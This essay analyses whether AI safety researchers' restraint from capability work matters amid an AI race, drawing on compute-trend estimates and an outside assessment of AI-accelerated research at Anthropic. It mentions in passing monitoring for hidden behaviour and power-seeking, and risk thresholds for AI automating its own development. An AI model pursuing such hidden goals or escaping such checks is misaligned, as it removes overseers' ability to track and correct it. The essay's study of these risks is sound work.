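# Race dynamics and safety researchers' restraint on capability work

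## Why some safety researchers avoid capability work, and two arguments that a race makes this mistaken

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals that the systems' makers never intended. Many of them worry most about future systems, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They believe they need to finish some of their work before AGI arrives, so a number of them decline to do, publish or support research that makes AI systems more capable. Others in the field share the worry but think this restraint is a mistake. They usually start by pointing out that AI development is a race, in which companies, and the United States and China behind them, build capability as fast as they can for fear that a rival will get there first.

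Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk from advanced AI, has used a simple example to show why a small change in when AGI arrives could matter so much. Suppose that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can do 900 of those in parallel. The other 100 fall into four blocks of 25 years each, and hiring more people cannot shorten a block because each step in it depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, then work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if the same work also completes all 900 parallel person-years. Soares offered these figures only as a toy example. But if some safety research is serial in this way, adding safety researchers cannot make up for the time lost to faster AI progress.

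### Capability work, safety work and the overlap

Capability work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, such as developing a better training method or doing the engineering needed to train a larger model. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. Safety work aims to reduce the harm that AI systems do or might do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides it into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse and hidden behaviour), alignment (making the system itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power) and systemic safety (addressing risks in the system's surroundings).

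The same research can improve both safety and capability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. A safety researcher may want this because it directs the model towards what people want. But people who rate summaries or code prefer the smarter ones, so training on their preferences can amount to making the model generally more intelligent, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out. They introduced the term "capability externality" for an increase in general capability that arises as a side effect of safety research.

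Researchers can sometimes separate the safety part of a goal from the capability part. For example, a model can become more truthful by being more accurate, better calibrated (more confident where it is more often right) or more honest about what it internally represents as true. Because accuracy is a form of general capability, Hendrycks and Mazeika advise people who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty. Capability work can also improve safety. Pretraining, which developers adopted to make models more accurate, also made them more robust.

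### Differential technological development

The principle behind this sorting is twenty years older than the advice. In *Existential risks*, Bostrom (2002) doubted that bans could stop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should try to hold back the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of the others. He called this differential technological development. His examples were developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves.

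Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, so he did not use the principle as a reason to slow AI. He thought superintelligence could help against other risks, and that people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. He also wrote that technologies that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, except that they are an advantage when responsible countries develop them. The paper that gave cautious researchers their principle therefore already contained a doubt about whether anyone can stop a profitable technology and a preference for the responsible side staying ahead. The arguments against restraint below use both as premises.

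Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the principle into advice for researchers starting a project. They recommend measuring a method's effect on both the safety goal, such as how well a model detects anomalous inputs, and a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. Two methods may improve a baseline model's safety score equally while only one also raises general capability. The overall effect of that method is unclear, because more capability can help or harm safety. Work that improves the balance between safety and capability is differential progress, though work that leaves capability unchanged is the more cautious choice.

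They also supply a questionnaire, which they filled in for several papers, including their own *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. In answer to the question of how the work might hasten general capabilities, they concede that the team modified a popular software library to make the language model GPT-2 run faster, which contributes to capability research. They add that other tools already gave similar speedups, so the marginal effect was low. That defence depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would supply a contribution if its author withheld it, and how soon.

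Some researchers say they cannot study long-term safety problems without advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers can leave that to the rest of the field and study the results afterwards. Their answer relies on replaceability, the assumption that others will do the work anyway, which people also use to argue that restraint is pointless.

### Who holds back, and from what

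Restraint, in its broad sense, means declining to do, publish, fund or deploy capability work that one could do. It can be a decision to stop, or a decision to pace: to slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Much of the disagreement about it depends on who is holding back. 307th (2023), in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, sorts slowdowns by whom they affect:

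- In individual withdrawal, a person who worries about AI risk stays out of capability work, or out of AI altogether.
- In voluntary co-ordination, companies agree to halt for a while. Only companies that already worry about the risk will join.
- In government enforcement, a rule binds everyone in its reach, including people who think the risk is imaginary.

Two cases fall between these. A company can hold back alone, with no agreement, which puts it in much the same position among its competitors as a lone researcher in the field. A national law binds every developer in the country but none abroad, so a country that slows down by itself is also acting unilaterally. 307th objects to nearly all individual withdrawal but does not rule out the other kinds.

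Not publishing research is also different from not doing it. MIRI continued its research but in 2018 adopted a policy of keeping most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit from doing so. 307th thinks such policies do damage because they keep alignment research from the people who build the most advanced systems and from other alignment researchers. The essay quotes someone who took part in MIRI's secrecy and later judged it excessive.

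One forum commenter made a rough calculation of how much safety progress might be lost if safety researchers stopped publishing. The commenter assumed that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one, that the two groups are equally able, and that safety progress would halve if no safety researcher published. On these assumptions, even if every safety researcher switched to capability work, capability progress would speed up by less than 10 per cent. The calculation supports openness unless safety results are unusually useful for building stronger systems, which is disputed.

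A commenter under the essay gave a more selective defence of withholding. The commenter would keep an idea private if, assuming it is true, anyone who builds AGI will have to discover it along the way. They would go on thinking about it and talk freely once somebody else had published it. Replaceability again counts in favour of restraint, because the world will get the idea anyway, so waiting loses little.

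### The irrelevance argument

The conclusion of the irrelevance argument is that restraint changes nothing. In the argument's first premise, "compute" means the amount of computation used to train, run and experiment on AI systems.

1. Compute, investment and competition set the pace of AI progress.
2. If one contributor withholds a contribution, others will soon supply it.
3. Nobody needs to avoid an act that makes no difference.

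Therefore a safety researcher need not avoid capability work.

Before writing the essay, 307th made this argument in a forum comment, noting that DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, Nvidia, universities all over the world and the Chinese government were advancing the field while computing power grew. 307th estimated that the date of AGI would move by "a small but real amount" if OpenAI left the race and by "About zero" if a bright PhD candidate did.

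The contrast shows how much the argument depends on the size of the actor. A premise that holds for a student may fail for a laboratory, and one about laboratories tells us little about a government. Data can bear on how fast others fill a gap, but the claim about acts that make no difference is an ethical one. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that capability work is permissible. Calling restraint a mistake also requires showing that it has a downside. 307th argues that it does, because a student who avoids every idea that might improve a model will end up understanding AI much less well, and adds that anyone who finds something worrying can simply not publish it.

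Another participant accepted much of this advice about learning but rejected the reasoning behind it. Most people's expected effect on anything large, including solving alignment, is close to zero, so a tiny effect cannot by itself settle what to do. On this view, a researcher should compare the small expected good of a career with its small expected harm.

### The ceding-ground argument

The ceding-ground argument has a stronger conclusion, that restraint by careful people makes the outcome worse.

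1. Rivals will not stop because a careful actor stops.
2. Restraint weakens the careful actor's position relative to those rivals.
3. Who leads affects how safely the most capable systems come into the world.

Therefore careful actors who hold back increase the danger.

In this debate, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. For a company or a country, a weaker position means a shorter lead or none. Anthropic defends its work at the frontier on such grounds. For a single researcher, a weaker position means one fewer worried person among those who make the decisions. In a 2023 essay, 307th thought it likely that the first AGI would be "built with utmost caution by people who take AI risk very seriously", and that this would no longer be so if such people succeeded in withdrawing from capability work. The essay adds that withdrawal would bring several indirect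 losses, since AI companies that worry about risk employ alignment researchers and give them access to compute and the newest models, and governments listen to warnings about AI partly because some of the field's leading capability researchers have signed them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had addressed a version of this argument the year before, in which research teams might say they must build powerful AI first because their motives are the purest. They called it "highly dubious" that any team could reliably sustain a large advantage over the whole field, and added that even such an advantage might reduce risk less than spending the same resources on safety research.

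A person can hold both the irrelevance argument and the ceding-ground argument, even though the first implies that restraint is harmless and the second that it is harmful. In a thought experiment from 307th's comments, the most worried fifth of capability researchers all leave for alignment work. 307th guesses that progress would slow by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and compute supplies half of the progress. Everyone who remains, however, is there partly because they lack concern about the risk. The departure therefore hardly changes when AGI arrives but greatly changes who builds it. Anyone who combines the arguments in this way must hold that a researcher's technical contribution is easy to replace but the same researcher's caution is not.

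### Soares's request

Soares (2023), in *Request*, accepted neither conclusion. In a short post that spring, he asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities and wrote that "pushing the frontier of AI capabilities in the current paradigm is highly anti-social". He addressed people who advance capabilities directly and for their own sake, and exempted alignment researchers whose work does so as a side effect they regret. He did not ask for a permanent halt. He thinks humanity has to build AGI eventually, but that everyone will die if it does so before it understands what it is doing.

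The post doesn't explicitly address either argument, but this belief gives him strong reason to reject both. If AGI built without understanding kills everyone no matter who builds it, a careful leader who lacks that understanding is no safer than a careless one. And because he is concerned with expected harm, even a contribution that raises the odds of that outcome only slightly counts as harmful.

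In the replies, a job-seeker asked whether Soares's request covered front-end programming at OpenAI, or engineering at a company that only builds products on other firms' models. Another reader answered that applying existing AI is acceptable but supporting a frontier company is not, even through front-end work. Someone else brought up ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. A published account of its tests of GPT-4 may have inspired the people who built AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals by itself. This commenter guessed that the effect was at most a few weeks' difference, since many others were building similar tools. Soares said that his request did not concern such cases.

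Other readers doubted that anyone can separate safety work from capability work. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, but its tools are also useful for debugging, which might help people build stronger models. A sceptic asked for one major advance that such research had decisively influenced. The best candidate offered was Hyena, a model design for handling very long texts. The Hyena paper cited interpretability work by Anthropic, but whether that work was decisive remained open.

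One commenter asked why the request should have "even a shred of efficacy, given that China exists". As worded, this is the irrelevance argument applied to countries, which says that stopping elsewhere achieves nothing because Chinese developers will carry on. It becomes the ceding-ground argument only if the commenter also claims that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one.

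## What sets the pace of frontier progress

The irrelevance argument starts from the claim that compute, investment and competition set the pace of AI progress. Testing that claim requires separating how much computation developers use from how well they use it. Researchers who study AI trends do this with a measure called effective compute.

### Effective compute and its two factors

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a given amount of compute yields. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, gives an example in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). If a developer trains a new model with twice the compute of the previous one, using methods that could have matched the previous model's performance with half its compute, effective compute has grown fourfold.

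If compute grows by a factor c in a year and efficiency by a factor e, effective compute grows by c × e. Analysts use logarithms to divide this growth between the two, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Efficiency's share of progress is then log e ÷ (log c + log e). Logarithms are also suitable because multiplying effective compute by a constant factor has tended to raise capability by a roughly constant amount.

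Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows about 5x a year. If efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x, and efficiency accounts for about 41 per cent of that growth on a log scale (ln 3 / ln 15). If it grows 6x, effective compute grows 30x, and efficiency accounts for about 53 per cent.

The older figure, 3x, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues compared 103 models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with 127 built on other designs. They estimated the total gain from better algorithms at about 20,000x over nine years, or 3x a year. They expressed this rate as a halving of the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about five to 14 months. The 6x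 figure comes from a December 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues and is also very uncertain. The table shows how much the answer depends on which figure is used, assuming compute grows 5x a year throughout.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share of progress from efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x (slow end of the 2024 interval) | 9x | 27% |
| 3x (2024 central estimate) | 15x | 41% |
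| 5.3x (fast end of the 2024 interval) | 27x | 51% |
| 6x (December 2025 estimate) | 30x | 53% |

Whichever grows faster, efficiency or compute, accounts for more than half of progress. Compute is the larger input under the older central estimate and slightly the smaller under the newer one, and nobody knows either growth rate well enough to settle which is larger. But even in the lowest row, better methods account for more than a quarter of progress.

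Part of the uncertainty comes from how researchers define "the same performance" when they estimate how much compute a new method saves. METR points out that earlier studies usually compared how well models predict text, which misses gains from later stages of training. Those stages produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the missed gains may be large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The faster progress came with a change of method, but reasoning models also use a lot of compute, so the change of method can't be separated cleanly from the effect of more compute.

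### Whether better methods depend on more compute

A defender of the irrelevance argument could accept that efficiency accounts for a large share of progress, but reply that efficiency gains themselves come from compute. A method may help only at large scale, or researchers may need large amounts of compute to discover it.

The transformer is the best-studied example of a method that improves performance at scale. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and it largely replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Ho and colleagues calculated that, for the same model size and data, a transformer matched what an older design would have achieved with about seven times the compute. On their logarithmic scale, that equals about 20 per cent of nine years of algorithmic gains, or nearly two years of progress.

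In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that no single number can describe algorithmic progress. They tried to account for the roughly 20,000x gain attributed to it by training small models with improvements removed and measuring how much each had contributed. The improvements they tested explained less than 10x. Adding others from the published literature still left the total below 100x, so most of the gain remained unexplained.

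Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of compute and fitted a curve to the best results each design achieved. They measured performance by loss, the size of a model's errors in predicting text. Reaching a lower loss takes more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the amounts of compute in use in 2017, they estimated the gap at about 77x. Choosing Adam over SGD, another rule for adjusting a model during training, seemed to help by the same factor at every scale, as did the smaller changes that separate a modern transformer from an early one. With the transformer's growing advantage included, they could account for a 6,930x gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch away from LSTMs.

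Effective compute therefore does not divide into physical compute and algorithmic efficiency as neatly as the formula suggests. Some of the apparent growth in efficiency came from developers scaling up, because the same idea produced larger gains at larger scale. For small models, algorithmic progress has been much slower than the usual figures suggest. To that extent, the study supports the first premise.

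But the benefit of more compute also depends on algorithms. Ho and colleagues note that their 20 per cent might be too low if the transformer also made it easier for developers to use more compute. Had developers been limited to LSTMs, the same chips would have produced considerably less progress. The results also suggest that improvements differ enormously in importance. Most of those that Gundlach and colleagues tested had little effect, so withholding one of them would have changed little. The transformer had a large effect, which a small experiment would have understated.

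### How much companies' private methods contribute

Published ideas are available to everyone, so they can't explain why one developer's models are better than another's. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines the role of methods that companies keep private. It uses the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. It divides the differences in performance among training compute, algorithmic progress shared by all developers, company-specific methods and model-specific features.

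One study attributes 14 to 18 per cent of the differences between models to company-specific effects, and takes this as strong evidence that some developers know things that others do not. Among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. At the frontier, though, growth in compute is the main driver of progress, outweighing all other sources of variation.

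This is the best direct support for the claim that compute is the main driver of progress, but it supports the irrelevance argument less than it might seem to. The 14 to 18 per cent leaves out ideas that spread through the field, because the study counts those as shared progress. An idea that one laboratory publishes and everyone adopts would barely affect that figure, however much it sped everyone up. The 61x gap may overstate what clever research achieves, since a small model can gain a lot from distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model), and the stronger model's compute isn't counted in the small model's total. The data also stop in March 2025, before AI systems took on much of the work of AI research.

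### Whether researchers can substitute for compute

Efficiency might also depend on compute because researchers test ideas by training models, and a large company may run many trials for each method it adopts. If researchers can't find new methods without chips, then compute determines how quickly they find them.

In *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks* (2025), Joel Becker of METR asks his audience how much a slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would delay the point when an AI agent can do a task that takes a person a month. He notes that the relevant compute could be what developers use for training, what they use for experiments, or all their research spending on compute.

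Suppose compute growth halves in logarithmic terms, from 5x to about 2.2x a year. Overall progress slows by about 30 per cent if efficiency keeps growing 3x a year, or by 50 per cent if efficiency growth depends so closely on compute that it halves too. The data so far don't show whether compute controls somewhat more than half of progress or nearly all of it.

Economists would ask how well labour can substitute for compute. At one extreme, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. At the other, a company short of chips can compensate by hiring more researchers, who choose their experiments more carefully. There is little evidence about which is closer to the truth. The most relevant recent work is on AI coding tools and makes a similar calculation about substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's job.

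Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, asked what this implies for "researcher uplift", the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has risen. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, spending all their time on the other work would only double it, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that the proportions are flexible or that much of the new code is of little use. Assuming that the code was as good as before, Kwa found an uplift of more than 2x under every model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions. One reader of Kwa's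 post suggested that developers may be testing more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

Doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of research, because experiments also need compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace rises as the square root of researchers' output when compute is fixed. Doubling the pace would then take four times the output, and 10 per cent more output would make research about 5 per cent faster.

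307th guessed that progress would slow by 5 to 10 per cent if the most worried fifth of capability researchers left. Under the same square-root assumption, losing a fifth of the labour would slow research on methods by about 11 per cent. If better methods supply between 41 and 53 per cent of progress, total progress would slow by about 4 to 6 per cent. The calculation illustrates how compute can matter a great deal without making labour irrelevant. It does not confirm the guess, since nobody has measured the square-root relationship and the calculation treats all researchers as equally productive.

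### How money turns into compute

Compute grows because investors fund chips and data centres, drawn by the revenue frontier companies earn from selling access to their models and by the hope of much more. The companies use this compute to train stronger models, which they can sell to more customers. Competition keeps them investing, because a company that stops risks losing its customers to one that continues.

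The cycle has been speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in the part of 2026 he covered. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI 3x to 4x. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that rate once it has most of the revenue.

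Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, the American broadcaster WPXI reported. Training compute can grow faster than spending because newer chips do more computation per dollar, and because a developer can devote more of its chips to a single training run and run it for longer.

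These sums are the strongest reason to think that large forces drive AI progress, because no researcher's career decision makes a visible difference to $725 billion. But the money depends partly on the research. Investors pay for compute because they expect models that people will buy, and whether such models exist depends partly on methods. It also depends on a few people's decisions, such as whether to release a model, how much to invest and what a government will allow. If investment sets the pace, then the pace depends on what boards, investors and officials choose to do, and we can infer little from that about whether their restraint would matter.

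### What changes when AI helps with the research

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His company benefits when people believe its models are powerful, though in the same essay he argued that the acceleration was a reason to slow down. Outside evidence came two months later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed look any outsider has had at the speed of a frontier company.

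METR's researchers spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training and compute data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but did not let them use the unreleased models directly. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

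The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. It fell to 1.4x when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so Anthropic's pace may not represent that of the frontier as a whole.

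The rise since late 2025 may also look steeper than it is because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch beforehand. The index consists of tasks that a computer can easily mark, and progress on open-ended work may be slower. However, the unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump and no lasting change in the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still make that argument.

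Anthropic's own public risk report, released in August, had found that AI was greatly speeding up progress but had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

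In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. A later Anthropic document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speedup of 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The two organisations' views are closer than their public statements suggest, and the difference between their estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

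The cause of the acceleration matters more for the irrelevance argument than its exact size. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. In informal polls, staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. The gap between 12x and 2x again suggests that much of research consists of things other than an individual's output.

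If the pace doubles while compute grows as before, the extra progress has to come from efficiency in the broad sense, which includes better training methods and data. At the earlier rates of 5x a year for compute and 3x for efficiency, and if the benchmark index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, efficiency would have to grow about 45x a year to double the pace. Its share of progress would rise from 41 to about 70 per cent. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic, because the input rates describe the whole field and the assumption about the index is only approximate. But it shows that a 2024 figure for compute's share may not hold in late 2026.

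Compute remains part of the explanation, however. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out a contribution from the compute that Anthropic uses to run its models as research assistants. A company that can turn chips into something like research labour can partly get around the limits on substituting compute for labour. This could make compute more important over time, even as a smaller share of it goes into training.

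It's less clear how AI's acceleration of research affects the importance of human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions, entirely by itself, to the most important stages of training. While that remains true, the people who decide what to try may gain influence, because each decision now starts more work. If AI takes over those decisions too, a human researcher's contribution will become easier to do without. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

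Anthropic's redactions to the assessment are some evidence that ideas matter as well as chips. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It has commercial reasons to keep secrets, and outsiders cannot check what it removed. Still, Anthropic would have little to protect if its knowledge did not help rivals who already have enough chips.

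### Three claims that people run together

People who argue that a race makes restraint pointless often conflate three claims: that compute is the largest input to AI progress, that ideas matter little, and that one person's choice matters little.

Compute was plausibly the largest input to progress up to early 2025. The older estimate of algorithmic efficiency implies this, and the study of 809 models supports it for the frontier. The newer estimate makes compute and algorithmic efficiency about equal, and METR's findings suggest that compute growth no longer explains most of the progress at Anthropic. These results don't change the importance of who has the chips, which is central to arguments about the American advantage over China.

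Ideas still matter even if compute is the largest input to progress, because other inputs can account for a quarter or half of the total. The transformer multiplied what developers could do with every chip they later bought, and among smaller models, some companies need 61 times as much compute as others to get the same result.

How much one person's choice matters is a separate question from whether compute or ideas drive progress, and depends on how many people contribute and how unequal they are. One person's choice could matter little even if ideas were responsible for all progress. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 equally able researchers, under the square-root assumption above, one departure would slow research by about 0.05 per cent, or about four hours a year. One person's choice could also matter in a field where compute dominates, if that person decides how a company uses its chips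 or has an idea that becomes more valuable with scale. For most researchers the effect on the pace is probably tiny, but that conclusion has to rest on their position in the field and how soon someone else would supply what they withhold, not on the size of the data centres.

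## How long a withheld contribution delays progress

The second premise of the irrelevance argument is that if one contributor withholds something, others will soon supply it. The effect of withholding an idea depends on how soon they do. The field loses a week at most if a rival would publish the idea next week, but loses the idea permanently if nobody else would ever have it. Most cases fall somewhere between, so it helps to treat replaceability as a length of time, measured by how much later the idea arrives when someone withholds it.

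### What a late idea costs the field

Suppose a researcher could release an idea on 1 January, and another group would release it on 1 July if the researcher didn't. Withholding the idea delays it by six months. This can't set the whole field back by more than six months, because by July everyone has what they would have had in January. It usually sets the field back by much less, since other work continues in the meantime.

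If effective compute grows 15x a year, a method that gets 10 per cent more out of any amount of compute is worth about 13 days of progress (ln 1.1 ÷ ln 15 = 0.035 years). A method that cuts the compute needed for a result by 10 per cent is worth about 14 days. Without the first method, the field runs 13 days behind where it would have been until the other group releases it in July, when the field catches up. On this simple model, AGI arrives later only if it was due before July, and then by 13 days.

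Withholding the same method delays progress by fewer days when progress is faster. The delay is about ten days if progress is 30x a year, and just over six if the original 15x takes six months instead of a year. Those days may matter more, though, if safety researchers have less time left.

Some ideas have effects that last after others have found them. Suppose a new tool lets researchers find efficiency gains 10 per cent faster. If efficiency supplies 41 per cent of progress, the field moves about 4 per cent faster and gains roughly a week over six months. It keeps that week after everyone has the tool, because the methods found in the meantime are already in use. A better product can have a similar effect if its revenue pays for more chips.

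Withholding an idea delays progress most when the idea opens a new line of research. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress. If its inventors had kept it to themselves and nobody else had found it for a year, much of what followed could have come up to a year later. The delay would probably have been shorter than that, since researchers would have had better chips when they worked through the follow-up ideas. Few researchers ever have an idea like this, and those who do may not recognise its importance. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, was modest at small scale. If a researcher withholds everything, most of the ideas will be worth days of progress or less, so most of the expected delay may come from the small chance that one is worth months.

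### One group among several

The delay caused by withholding a result depends on how many others are looking for it. Suppose that n groups work independently and each has a probability p of finding and releasing the result within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 1−(1−p)^n. With p = 0.3 and five groups, this is 83 per cent. If one group drops out, it falls to 76 per cent. With 20 groups, one departure lowers it only from 99.92 to 99.89 per cent.

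We can turn these figures into waiting times by assuming that each group is equally likely to succeed at any moment. Five groups then take 6.7 months on average to release the result, and four take 8.4 months. A group that never joins the search therefore delays the result by about seven weeks. A group that finds the result and withholds it causes a delay of the full 8.4 months, because one of the other four must then find it. Contributions are therefore harder to replace once somebody has made them, and "someone else will do it" is a better argument when choosing a field than when deciding whether to publish a finished result. Even so, if the result is the 13-day method above, withholding it for 8.4 months never puts the field more than 13 days behind.

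The formula assumes that the groups are independent, but AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies. If five groups tend to succeed or fail together, they provide fewer than five independent chances. Their attitudes to publication can also be linked. Persuading the other groups to withhold their results achieves far more than dropping out alone. The probability p combines the chance of finding something with the chance of releasing it, so if all five groups become half as willing to release, p falls to 0.15 and the chance of a release falls from 83 to 56 per cent.

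### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same formula to describe a danger of acting alone. In its scenario, several people could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous finding. All of them want only the common good, but each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, p is the chance that one person mistakes it for a good one, and 1−(1−p)^N is the chance that at least one of N people does.

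In one of their examples, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the step is −1. A single person would wrongly take the step about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does so is about half. The most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

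Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, until the group acts about as often as it should. They can talk to each other, defer to others, or, if they can't communicate, estimate the step's value assuming they are the most optimistic person in the group. In a version of the model where the true value also varies, by as much as the errors do, a member of a group of two should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and the threshold rises to 1 in a group of four.

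The unilateralist's curse implies that researchers should be more careful about publishing a result when many others could publish it too, whereas the irrelevance argument implies that they can stop worrying. A researcher who knows that several others have found a result and kept quiet about it should suspect that the others saw a risk.

One of their historical examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he feared a German bomb, and he set off the British atomic project by confiding in colleagues. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

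The model does not fit an AI race in every respect. It assumes that everyone wants the common good, whereas companies also want customers. It also assumes that the value of a step does not depend on who takes it, which contradicts the ceding-ground argument. The curse can also work in reverse, because the most pessimistic person can block a worthwhile project that needs everyone to take part. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a forum, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

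### How often people make the same discovery

The numbers above are assumptions, and p is hard to measure. The oldest evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made at roughly the same time. They concluded that once its preconditions are in place, an invention is inevitable and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples by 1961, according to an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). He also observed that scholars had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century. Other examples include the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each patented in 1959.

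Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that multiple independent discoveries suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Knowledge and tools accumulate whatever one researcher does, but attention falls if enough researchers hold back.

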